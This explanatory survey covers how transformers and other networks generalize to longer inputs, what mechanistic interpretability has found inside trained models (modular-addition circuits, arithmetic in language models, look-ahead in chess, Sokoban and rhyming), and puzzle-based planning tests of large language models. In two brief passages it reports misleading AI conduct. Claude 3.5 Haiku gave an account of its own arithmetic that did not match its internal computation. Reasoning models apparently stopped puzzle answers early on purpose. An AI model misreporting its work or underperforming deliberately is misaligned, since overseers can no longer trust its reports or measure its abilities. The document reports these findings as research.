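In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind used this hierarchy to order 15 tasks and trained 20,910 networks on them. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They counted a task as solved if the best network of a given type averaged at least 90% accuracy on the longer inputs.

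| Network | Regular tasks solved (of 4) | Context-free (of 4) | Context-sensitive (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that protect its memory | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrent networks mostly followed the hierarchy. Simple ones could not reverse a string, but those with a stack did so perfectly. Only those with a tape could write a string twice or add binary numbers. No type of network solved binary multiplication.

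The Chomsky hierarchy didn't predict which tasks transformers could solve. Their best accuracy on parity was 52%, although parity is a regular task that needs only one bit of memory. The task used all the bits, so the networks did not have to find a hidden subset. Yet transformers solved sorting, which is context-sensitive. The lists contained only a few different symbols, so sorting them only required comparing how often each occurred, which suits attention.

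In 2024, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offered an explanation for the failure on parity. They proved that if a transformer computes parity on long inputs, tiny changes to its weights ruin its answers. Gradient descent is unlikely to arrive at such an isolated solution and tends to find functions whose output depends less on any single bit.

These experiments used small transformers that had to answer without writing intermediate steps. They don't show what a transformer can learn from worked examples.

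### Tasks with a short transformer program

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues at Apple conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs tends to work on longer ones if a short program in RASP, the programming language that mirrors transformer layers, solves the task at every length. Their version of RASP leaves out operations that transformers rarely learn, such as complicated arithmetic on positions.

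A program can copy a string with no repeated symbols by searching the original for the last symbol it wrote, then writing the symbol that comes after it. This works at any length, and trained transformers also copied strings longer than those in their training data. If symbols repeat, the search finds several places and the program fails. The transformers also failed on longer strings of this kind.

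Changing the format of a task can make a short program possible. If the model writes the ones digit of a sum first and every digit is labeled with its place, the program only has to combine two digits and a carry at each step. Zhou and colleagues improved length generalization on addition this way, and on parity by adding intermediate steps.

According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, models trained with such formats usually handle inputs two to three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. Some methods do better. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues gave a transformer a code for each digit's place in its number, trained it on numbers of up to 20 digits, and reached 99% accuracy on sums of 100-digit numbers.

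### When success on short inputs guarantees success on long ones

Xinting Huang and colleagues made the conjecture precise at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Their version uses C-RASP, a simple language that can count how many earlier tokens meet a condition, add these counts and compare them. A C-RASP program can check whether a text contains more ones than zeros, but none can compute parity.

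The theorem by Huang and colleagues is about an idealized learner, not gradient descent. As Jiang and colleagues explain, this learner picks a transformer that is correct on every input up to some length, and it prefers small, simple ones. If C-RASP can solve the task, the learner's transformer is correct at every length once the training inputs are long enough. Huang and colleagues also trained real transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The transformers generally worked on longer inputs when the task was in C-RASP, and generally didn't when it was outside. Jiang and colleagues extended the guarantee to models that learn from chains of thought, a setting in which C-RASP can also solve parity.

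The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. In 2025 Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li calculated this for several kinds of program, including finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. If the correct automaton has n states, a learner that always chooses the smallest automaton that fits the training data needs inputs only up to length 2n − 2. Parity takes two states, so inputs of up to two bits would be enough. Transformers struggle with parity, although it is about as simple as possible for a learner that prefers small automata.

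Chen, Ma and Li also found bounds for C-RASP programs with one layer and some with two. In the same year, Zachary Izzo, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee derived the first bounds for transformers with one or two layers. But in 2026 Andy Yang and colleagues proved that no general method can calculate a bound for C-RASP, even with two layers. So even if we know the size of the correct program, we cannot always calculate a length up to which testing would be enough. With fixed precision such a length exists, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

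### Copying a Turing machine's tape

Kaiying Hou and colleagues looked for a single format that suits every algorithm. In their format, called Turing Programs and published in 2025, the model writes out the tape of a Turing machine after each step. Each new version of the tape is a copy of the previous one with a small change, so the model mainly has to learn to copy long texts.

A transformer trained on numbers of up to 50 digits got 98% of sums right with 100-digit numbers, and it did about as well at multiplying numbers that long by one- or three-digit numbers. Transformers could also imitate randomly generated Turing machines on inputs longer than those in training.

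This is strong evidence that the method isn't specific to arithmetic, but doubling the length is far from handling every length. The texts also become very long. Simulating 1,000 steps of a machine with a tape of 100 cells takes about 100,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 in the constructions that record only the change made at each step.

In 2025, Nayoung Lee and colleagues reduced the need for long worked examples. They trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 10 digits, had it solve slightly longer problems, and then trained it on its own answers. They repeated the last two steps until it could add 100-digit numbers.

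### Why training misses multiplication

Multiplication is harder for transformers to learn than addition. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers, but only 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers. They also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. It was more likely to be right if it had seen the same partial calculations in training, so they concluded that it was matching familiar pieces rather than following a general procedure.

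In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a much smaller case, a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, about a thousandth of all such products. It got 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of complete answers. A 12-layer transformer did no better. Size may still help, since the paper cites a model with two billion weights that reached 95%.

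The network quickly learned the last two digits of the product and the first digit. It later learned the third digit from the right, but it never learned the four digits in between. To see why these are harder, take 12 × 34:

1. The ones digit comes from 2 × 4 = 8.
2. The tens digit comes from 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The hundreds digit comes from 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4. The answer is 408.

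When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digit of the answer depends on just one product of two digits, while the fourth digit from the right depends on ten. As with parity, combining only a few of the relevant inputs barely improves a network's predictions, so gradient descent gets little signal for learning to combine the rest.

Other experiments have found that transformers don't learn the digits in the order of the written method. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), transformers that multiplied a long number by a single digit learned the digits of the answer largely independently. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers that multiplied numbers of 40 or 50 digits by a single digit learned the answer's digits from both ends at once, although carries only move from right to left. The order in which they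 learned the digits followed how much information the input gives about each one.

### Two ways to repair the training

Standard training had failed to find weights that let the small transformer do the task, but Bai and colleagues found some by training the same design in a different way. At first, the training examples included the steps of the calculation, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. The researchers then removed eight tokens of these steps after each round of training, until only the question and the answer were left. The trained network got 100% of the test problems right without writing any steps.

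Their other repair used no written steps. For each digit of the answer, they calculated the sum that determines it, including the carry. For 12 × 34, these sums are 8, 10 and 4. They then added a loss term that trained the network to represent each digit's sum in its second layer. The network reached 99%.

Both methods give the network some information about how to multiply, and Bai and colleagues point out that the second is specific to this task. They tested only four-digit numbers, so they did not find out whether either network had learned an algorithm that works on longer ones.

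Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained a network that does work on much longer inputs. The network has only 321 weights. At each step, it updates every cell in a grid of numbers from the cell's own value and those of its immediate neighbours, then rounds the results to whole numbers. The grid starts with the products of all pairs of binary digits. The network moves these products into the first column, where each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes half of the rest to the next cell.

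For 3 × 3, the first column goes through these stages after the products arrive:

| Stage | Worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 4 | Worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products in place | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After one more step | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After another step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 9 at every stage, and the last row is 9 in binary, with the ones digit first. Wei trained the network on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it made no errors on random pairs at any tested length up to 4,096 bits.

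Wei argues that multiplication only seems to require long-distance connections because transformers read numbers as a row of digits. But the grid already contains every product of two digits, and the training examples show the correct next state after each step. The network therefore only has to learn the rule for a single step, not discover how to multiply. Even so, transformers and other networks that learned to predict single steps perfectly from the same grids failed on longer numbers, when they had to apply what they had learned many times in a row. Wei attributes the transformers' failure partly to attention, whose averages change with the size of the grid.

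The network in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reads text instead of a prepared grid. It is based on Mamba, a recurrent design with a fixed-size internal memory, and it can use a tool to read a longer external memory. It trained on written calculations in which the first number had up to 20 digits, and its multiplications stayed correct up to 1,000 digits, the longest length tested. Transformers trained on the same kind of calculations generally did worse on longer problems.

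## What has been found inside trained networks

Testing a network on long inputs can show that its method stops working, but not what the method is. Researchers try to identify the method by tracing how the trained network gets from its input to its output, which they call mechanistic interpretability.

### How to test for an algorithm

A network that computes 2(x + 1) by adding one and then doubling should contain a number equal to x + 1, which is 4 when the input is 3. If researchers find such a number, they change the 4 to a 6 while the network is processing the input 3. If the network doubles this number, it will now output 12 instead of 8. If the output stays at 8, the network doesn't use the number, however well it matches x + 1.

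The last step matters because networks contain a lot of information that they never use. Researchers often look for a quantity with a probe, a simple formula trained to read it from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. To test whether the network uses it, researchers use patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of the network into another, or ablation, which sets some of them to zero or to their average. Compiled networks are useful for checking these methods.

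### Addition on a clock

Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number, as the hours on a clock do. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so on a 12-hour dial 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. These angles add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

A network can store a position on the dial as two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

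cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.866 and 0.5 for 5. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.866, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer had learned to add in this way. They trained it to add on a dial with 113 positions, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as if it had stored a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalization grokking.

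Neighbouring numbers on such a dial are only about 3 degrees apart, so a single circle would barely separate the correct answer from the next number. The network used five circles, on which adding one moves forward by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions instead of one. For every possible answer, the network takes the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum on each circle, then adds up the five cosines. If all the circles count equally, the correct answer gets 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. The next number gets 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

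Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. Of the 512 units in the network's ReLU layer, 433 mostly followed just one of the five circles. Replacing these units with the corresponding formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five circles from the output made the predictions clearly worse. Removing everything except the five circles reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

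They also followed the algorithm through training. The network first memorized the training pairs. The circles then formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, when the memorized answers faded. The likely cause is weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights towards zero. The circles need smaller weights than the memorized table does, and without weight decay or something similar, the network only memorized the training pairs.

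Unlike the networks that learned multiplication from worked steps, this one was trained only on questions and answers, with no trigonometry supplied. This is strong evidence that gradient descent can find a compact algorithm by itself. However, the algorithm covers only 113 numbers, and the network cannot represent any others. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric formulas in a network that does modular addition with images, so the method isn't limited to transformers that read numbers as tokens.

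### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks place numbers on a circle but then average the two points instead of adding their angles.

On the 12-hour dial, 9 and 5 add up to 2, as do 8 and 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint of 12 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies in the direction of 1. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The areas closest to each line look like pizza slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm. They called the other one the Clock.

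The Pizza algorithm cannot determine the sum of two numbers that are opposite each other on the dial, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Both 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 have this midpoint, although the first sum is 2 and the second is 12. The networks make up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one network, a single circle gave only 33% accuracy, but three circles together gave 91%.

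Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. The Clock has to multiply numbers from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU. Zhong and colleagues trained one transformer with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention weights. The first learned the Clock and the second learned the Pizza. They could tell the algorithms apart because the Pizza gives less confident answers when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. For individual circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the second network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

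Small changes in a network's size or starting weights can also switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks use neither. Morrison's small networks learned new functions at different speeds, which was an earlier hint of such differences. Here researchers could see the difference directly, although it took a lot of work even for a one-layer network.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

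Language models have much larger networks, and they learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers disagree about how they do it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in two versions of Llama 3 and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 units in each of the later layers were enough to get most arithmetic problems right. Each unit responded to a simple pattern. For example, one was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely as answers.

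Several patterns together can determine the answer, though no single one does. For 226 − 68, one unit might favour results from 150 to 180, another results that end in 8, and a third results below 165. Only 158 fits all three patterns. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and could sort 91% of the most important units into heuristic types like these.

To test whether the model depends on these units, the researchers switched off one type at a time. On problems that matched the type's pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. On average, more heuristics applied to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually during training, without a sudden change like the one in grokking.

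Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a different conclusion from largely the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number as a position on a straight line and on four circles, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions. They call this shape a helix, since a line combined with a circle makes a spiral. For 36 + 59, adding 6 and 9 on the ten-position circle gives 5, and adding 36 and 59 on the 100-position circle gives 95.

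To test this by patching, they gave GPT-J one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with those the helix formula predicts for a different number. This shifted the model's answer towards the new sum, with up to 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations. The formula was less successful on some other tasks, reaching 66% for multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

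In GPT-J, the addition happens in stages:

1. The first layer places the two numbers on the helix.
2. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both positions to the end of the text.
3. Layers 14 to 18 produce the position of the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that position into a token.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the third stage works. They suspect that the layers use the same trigonometric formulas as the Clock, but they observed only the layers' inputs and outputs.

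The third account, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the rough size of the answer, around 92. A parallel path determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, an explanation drawn from text about arithmetic rather than from its own computation.

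### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Nikankin and colleagues count a unit that responds whenever a sum ends in 8 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads a circle with ten positions. Anthropic's two paths also fit the helix fairly well, since the line and the circle with 100 positions give a number's size and the circle with ten gives its last digit.

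The accounts conflict over what produces the sum. If the models rotate positions on a circle, one operation gives the last digit of every sum. Anthropic's researchers instead describe the exact path as a lookup table, which would be easy to memorize because it needs at most 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits. In the account by Nikankin and colleagues, there is no general operation, and a model answers correctly when enough separate rules support the right answer. They call the trigonometric features "only a partial view".

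Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model could use the Clock and other methods at once. That currently seems the most likely explanation. GPT-J correctly added two numbers below 100 only 80.5% of the time, and Pythia did so 77.2% of the time. An exact algorithm would not fail on one easy sum in five, although a noisy version of one might. Settling the matter would require finding the step that combines the two numbers and showing what happens when it changes.

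All these mechanisms handle short numbers. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama read a number like 226 as a single token, so they don't have to line up digits or pass on carries. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that models that read each digit separately must use additional methods, and Nikankin and colleagues say that a similar analysis of such models might lead to different conclusions. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a model adds 20-digit numbers, or how it adds when it can write out the steps.

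Curves like these are also useful outside arithmetic. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters written so far as a position on one curve, and the line width as a position on another. Attention rotates one curve against the other to compute how much space is left, and later layers compare this with the length of the next word. Counting characters helps the model predict text, though nobody set out to teach it to count.

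### Looking ahead in games

Planning is harder to detect than addition, because a network can often choose a good move without considering what comes next. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million chess games. The network learned to predict the chess program Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning for every legal move. It rates each legal move in one forward pass and plays the best, without trying out any replies. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

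A network can play chess strikingly well without the kind of human-written search procedure that AlphaGo relied on. But Stockfish produced the training data by searching through many possible continuations, so the network learned from the results of another program's planning. Its playing strength also doesn't show whether it looks ahead or just recognizes promising positions.

Erik Jenner and colleagues investigated this in 2024 with the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program. Leela normally combines its network with search, but they used the network alone. In puzzles where the best move depends on what happens later, they patched the internal numbers for one square at a time. As expected, patching the squares involved in the next move had a large effect on the network's choice. Patching the square that Leela would move to after the opponent's reply also had an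 unusually large effect, although no piece was about to move there. In positions with one clear best line of play, a probe could read this later move from the network with 92% accuracy.

In 2025, Diogo Cruz found signs that the same network takes account of positions up to seven moves ahead and of more than one line of play. How far it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play it by trial and error. They gave the network no rules for simulating the game and no search procedure, but it solved more puzzles when it ran a few extra times before its first move.

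Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found plans inside a network of this kind. For each square of the board, they could use a probe to read the direction in which the network would later push a box off that square. When they changed the internal numbers that the probe had identified, the network followed the changed plan. The plans also improved as the network ran, which explains why extra time helped.

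Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that such a network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They later worked out part of the algorithm from the weights. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares until they meet. If a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for another route. They also noticed that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a difficult puzzle, which gives it more time to finish its plan.

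This is a search algorithm learned through training, in a network with only about 1.3 million weights. The result weakens Chollet's claim that planning is out of reach, at least for networks that run repeatedly. But the network was trained on hundreds of thousands of levels of a single game with fixed rules, while people can plan in a new game after reading its instructions.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

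Anthropic's researchers used rhyming couplets to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one token at a time, plans ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A feature is a pattern of internal numbers that stands for a particular concept.) The researchers had expected the model to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", but didn't rhyme.

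The planned word therefore influences the words before it, as a goal would. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or it may sometimes plan in a way their method cannot detect.

| Network | Task | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leela (Jenner and colleagues) | Chess | Its own next move after the opponent's reply |
| Leela (Cruz) | Chess | Up to seven moves |
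| Sokoban network (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Pushing boxes | About 50 steps |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | Rhyming couplets | The end of the next line, usually less than ten words |

These distances are for a network that doesn't write down its plan. A model that writes a chain of thought can plan much further ahead in its text.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions without having learned the rule that generated the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Given a planet's earlier positions, it predicted the next ones almost perfectly.

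The planets in the simulation obey Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned to use this law, it should be easy to train it a little further to output the force on a planet. Vafa and colleagues tried this, and the predicted forces were poor. They then had a program search for the formula that best matched the predictions. It found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law.

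One explanation is that predicting the next position doesn't require calculating forces. A planet moves in an ellipse, so a network can estimate the ellipse from the earlier positions and continue along it. This method would also be compact, though less general than Newton's law, which applies to falling apples and rockets as well. The network fits well with Chollet's description of neural networks, which he contrasted with people who work out the physics and then land a rocket on the moon.

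A network that fails to learn forces quickly may still contain information about them. The formulas might also reflect the additional training more than what the network had learned before it. Still, the experiment shows that accurate predictions on new examples are weak evidence that a network has learned any particular law or algorithm.

### The hypothesis that training searches for programs

In January 2026, Zach Furman proposed that deep learning works so well because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, meaning that training searches for a simple program that explains the data. He didn't claim the idea was new. He said many researchers at leading AI companies already believe something like it but rarely write it down.

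The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. Suppose the data are the digits 01 repeated 500 times. A program that repeats "01" might take 100 bits, while one that lists all the digits needs at least 1,000. The first gets at least 2⁹⁰⁰ times as much weight, so the method assigns a high probability to 0 as the next digit.

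Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a computer can produce. Its total error exceeds that of any competing program by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the competitor's complexity. No computer can carry it out exactly, and even the known approximations take exponential time. Furman suggests that gradient descent achieves similar results in a practical amount of time.

His direct evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have analyzed. Besides modular addition, he mentions an image-recognition network that Chris Olah and colleagues examined in 2020. It detects cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which in turn combine detectors for simpler shapes. The network also uses many of these detectors to recognize other objects, much as programs reuse subroutines.

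He also argues that the hypothesis would explain three puzzling facts about deep learning:

- Networks of practical size can classify images with a million pixels, although most functions of so many inputs would need impossibly large networks. This makes sense if the functions people care about consist of many small steps, as programs do.
- In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a network that learns to recognize photographs can also memorize the same photographs with random labels. It could therefore have memorized the real labels as well, but it learned something that works on new photographs. A preference for simple programs explains this, because random labels have no short program.
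- Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations when they learn from similar data, as they might if they were all finding the same few good programs.

These facts suggest that training favours simple solutions of some kind, but they don't show that program length is the right measure of simplicity. A bias toward smooth functions or small weights could explain some of the same facts, and in modular addition a bias toward small weights favoured the algorithm.

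### Gaps and objections

Furman himself describes two large gaps in the hypothesis. One is that nobody has defined what a program is inside a network. Changing one symbol in a program can produce an entirely different program, but weights are continuous, so someone could move them gradually from one algorithm to another with no point where the first stops and the second begins. He hopes to solve this by studying weights that can change without affecting the output. For example, if a unit is never active, its outgoing weights don't matter, and the network behaves like a smaller one.

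The other gap is how gradient descent could find short programs at all, since it follows only the local slope of the loss. In some cases it clearly doesn't. A reader pointed out that tasks based on parity have a very short program that training often misses. Furman agreed and added pseudorandom functions, which computers use in encryption. These also have short programs, but if gradient descent could learn them efficiently, it could break the encryption. So training can find at most the programs it can build in steps that each reduce the loss.

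Another reader objected that every setting of a given network's weights takes up the same number of bits, so no setting is a shorter program than another. The reader suggested that training finds simple functions rather than short programs. Furman replied that some of these networks are effectively much smaller than others, because many of their weights have no effect. He also insisted that functions are different from programs. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and further training will then change them differently, as Morrison had also observed.

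The same reader doubted that a general preference for simplicity could be enough, because a network's design and the preparation of its training data greatly affect how well it generalizes. For example, changing how the digits are marked can determine whether a transformer can add numbers longer than those it was trained on (length generalization), although the shortest program for addition stays the same.

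The hardest objection to answer is that researchers notice only what they can interpret. Studies of networks that nobody can make sense of usually go unpublished, so the famous examples tend to be networks that learned a neat algorithm. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their heuristics by looking for patterns that people can recognize, so their choice of categories may have influenced what they found.

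Furman accepts that complete, clean explanations are very rare, but thinks the tools may be the reason. He cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip while it ran old video games. They could see which transistors each game needed, but couldn't work out how the chip worked, although it was certainly running programs. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that messy networks contain no programs. But if a messy network counts as a program nobody can read yet, it is hard to say what would be evidence against the hypothesis.

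Other theorists are trying to explain deep learning without identifying any algorithms. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for "learning mechanics", which describes training through overall statistics and makes numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability rather than replace it. Such a theory might predict how a network's accuracy improves with more data, regardless of whether the network adds using the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a bag of heuristics.

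## Puzzle and planning tests of large language models

The Sokoban and chess networks each learned to look ahead in a single game. Researchers test whether language models can plan more generally by giving them written puzzles and checking every move of their answers.

### What a planning problem is

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, with rules for when each action is possible and how it changes the state. A plan is a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

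*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three blocks and three places to stack them. Block B starts on top of block A in the first place, block C is in the second, and the third is empty. The goal is to have A in the first place, B in the second and C in the third. Only the top block of a stack can move.

Even in this example, the obvious first move is wrong. Moving B straight to the second place would put it on top of C and block C from moving. The plan has to move C to the third place first, and then B to the second.

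Three blocks in three places have 60 arrangements, and ten blocks have about 240 million. Classical planners, which are conventional programs for such problems, search through the arrangements and use estimates of the distance to the goal to skip most of them.

A correct plan from a language model is harder to interpret, because the internet contains many solved block puzzles. Researchers also test models with all object and action names replaced by random strings, so "Move block B" might become "xk4 q9", while the rules stay the same. The problem is equally hard for a classical planner, but remembered texts about stacking blocks are much less useful to a model that relies on them.

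### PlanBench and the case for an external checker

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) is a set of tests based on problems from the International Planning Competition, in which planning programs compete. Earlier tests had mostly used everyday tasks, for which a model can often retrieve a suitable plan from its training data. Even the best models of the time did badly on PlanBench, and renaming everything in the problems made them fail almost completely. The problems were small. According to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the block problems involved at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps.

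Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked with Valmeekam on these tests, concluded that language models cannot plan on their own but can help with planning. In 2024 he and his colleagues proposed having a model suggest plans and an external program check them. If a plan puts B on C and then moves C, the checker reports that C is no longer on top, and the model tries again. Any plan that passes is valid, however unreliable the model is. A model that is right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one valid plan in ten independent attempts.

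This is a sound way to build a reliable system, whether or not Kambhampati is right about what models can do alone. But if the rules are precise enough for a checker, a classical planner can usually use them too. The language model is therefore most useful when part of the problem is described only in ordinary language.

Also in 2024, Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Shojaee and colleagues note that o1 did much better than earlier models, but its results left open how far the improvement would extend to harder problems.

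### Four puzzles of increasing size

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested large language models on four puzzles. They made each puzzle harder by adding pieces while keeping the rules the same.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
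| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

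The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers collected 25 answers for each puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models could solve somewhat larger puzzles, but their accuracy also fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy fell to nearly zero, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

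Shojaee and colleagues added a recursive algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt as pseudocode, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. To move three disks to the third peg, the algorithm moves the top two to the middle peg, then the largest to the third peg, and finally the other two onto it. It moves two disks in the same way. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

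They found the same for Checker Jumping, but that test is less convincing. The algorithm they supplied tries moves one at a time and backtracks when it reaches a dead end, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution, and the search can take far more than 24 steps.

### Which findings survived the replies

The paper attracted a lot of press coverage and several replies. The best known is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

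One of Lawsen's objections was plainly correct. The original study included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these puzzles, but they point out that the models already failed on puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved.

Lawsen also argued that long answers exceed the models' token limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models stopped early on purpose, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But the models also made illegal or wrong moves well before the end. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came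 after about 100 of the 1,023 moves.

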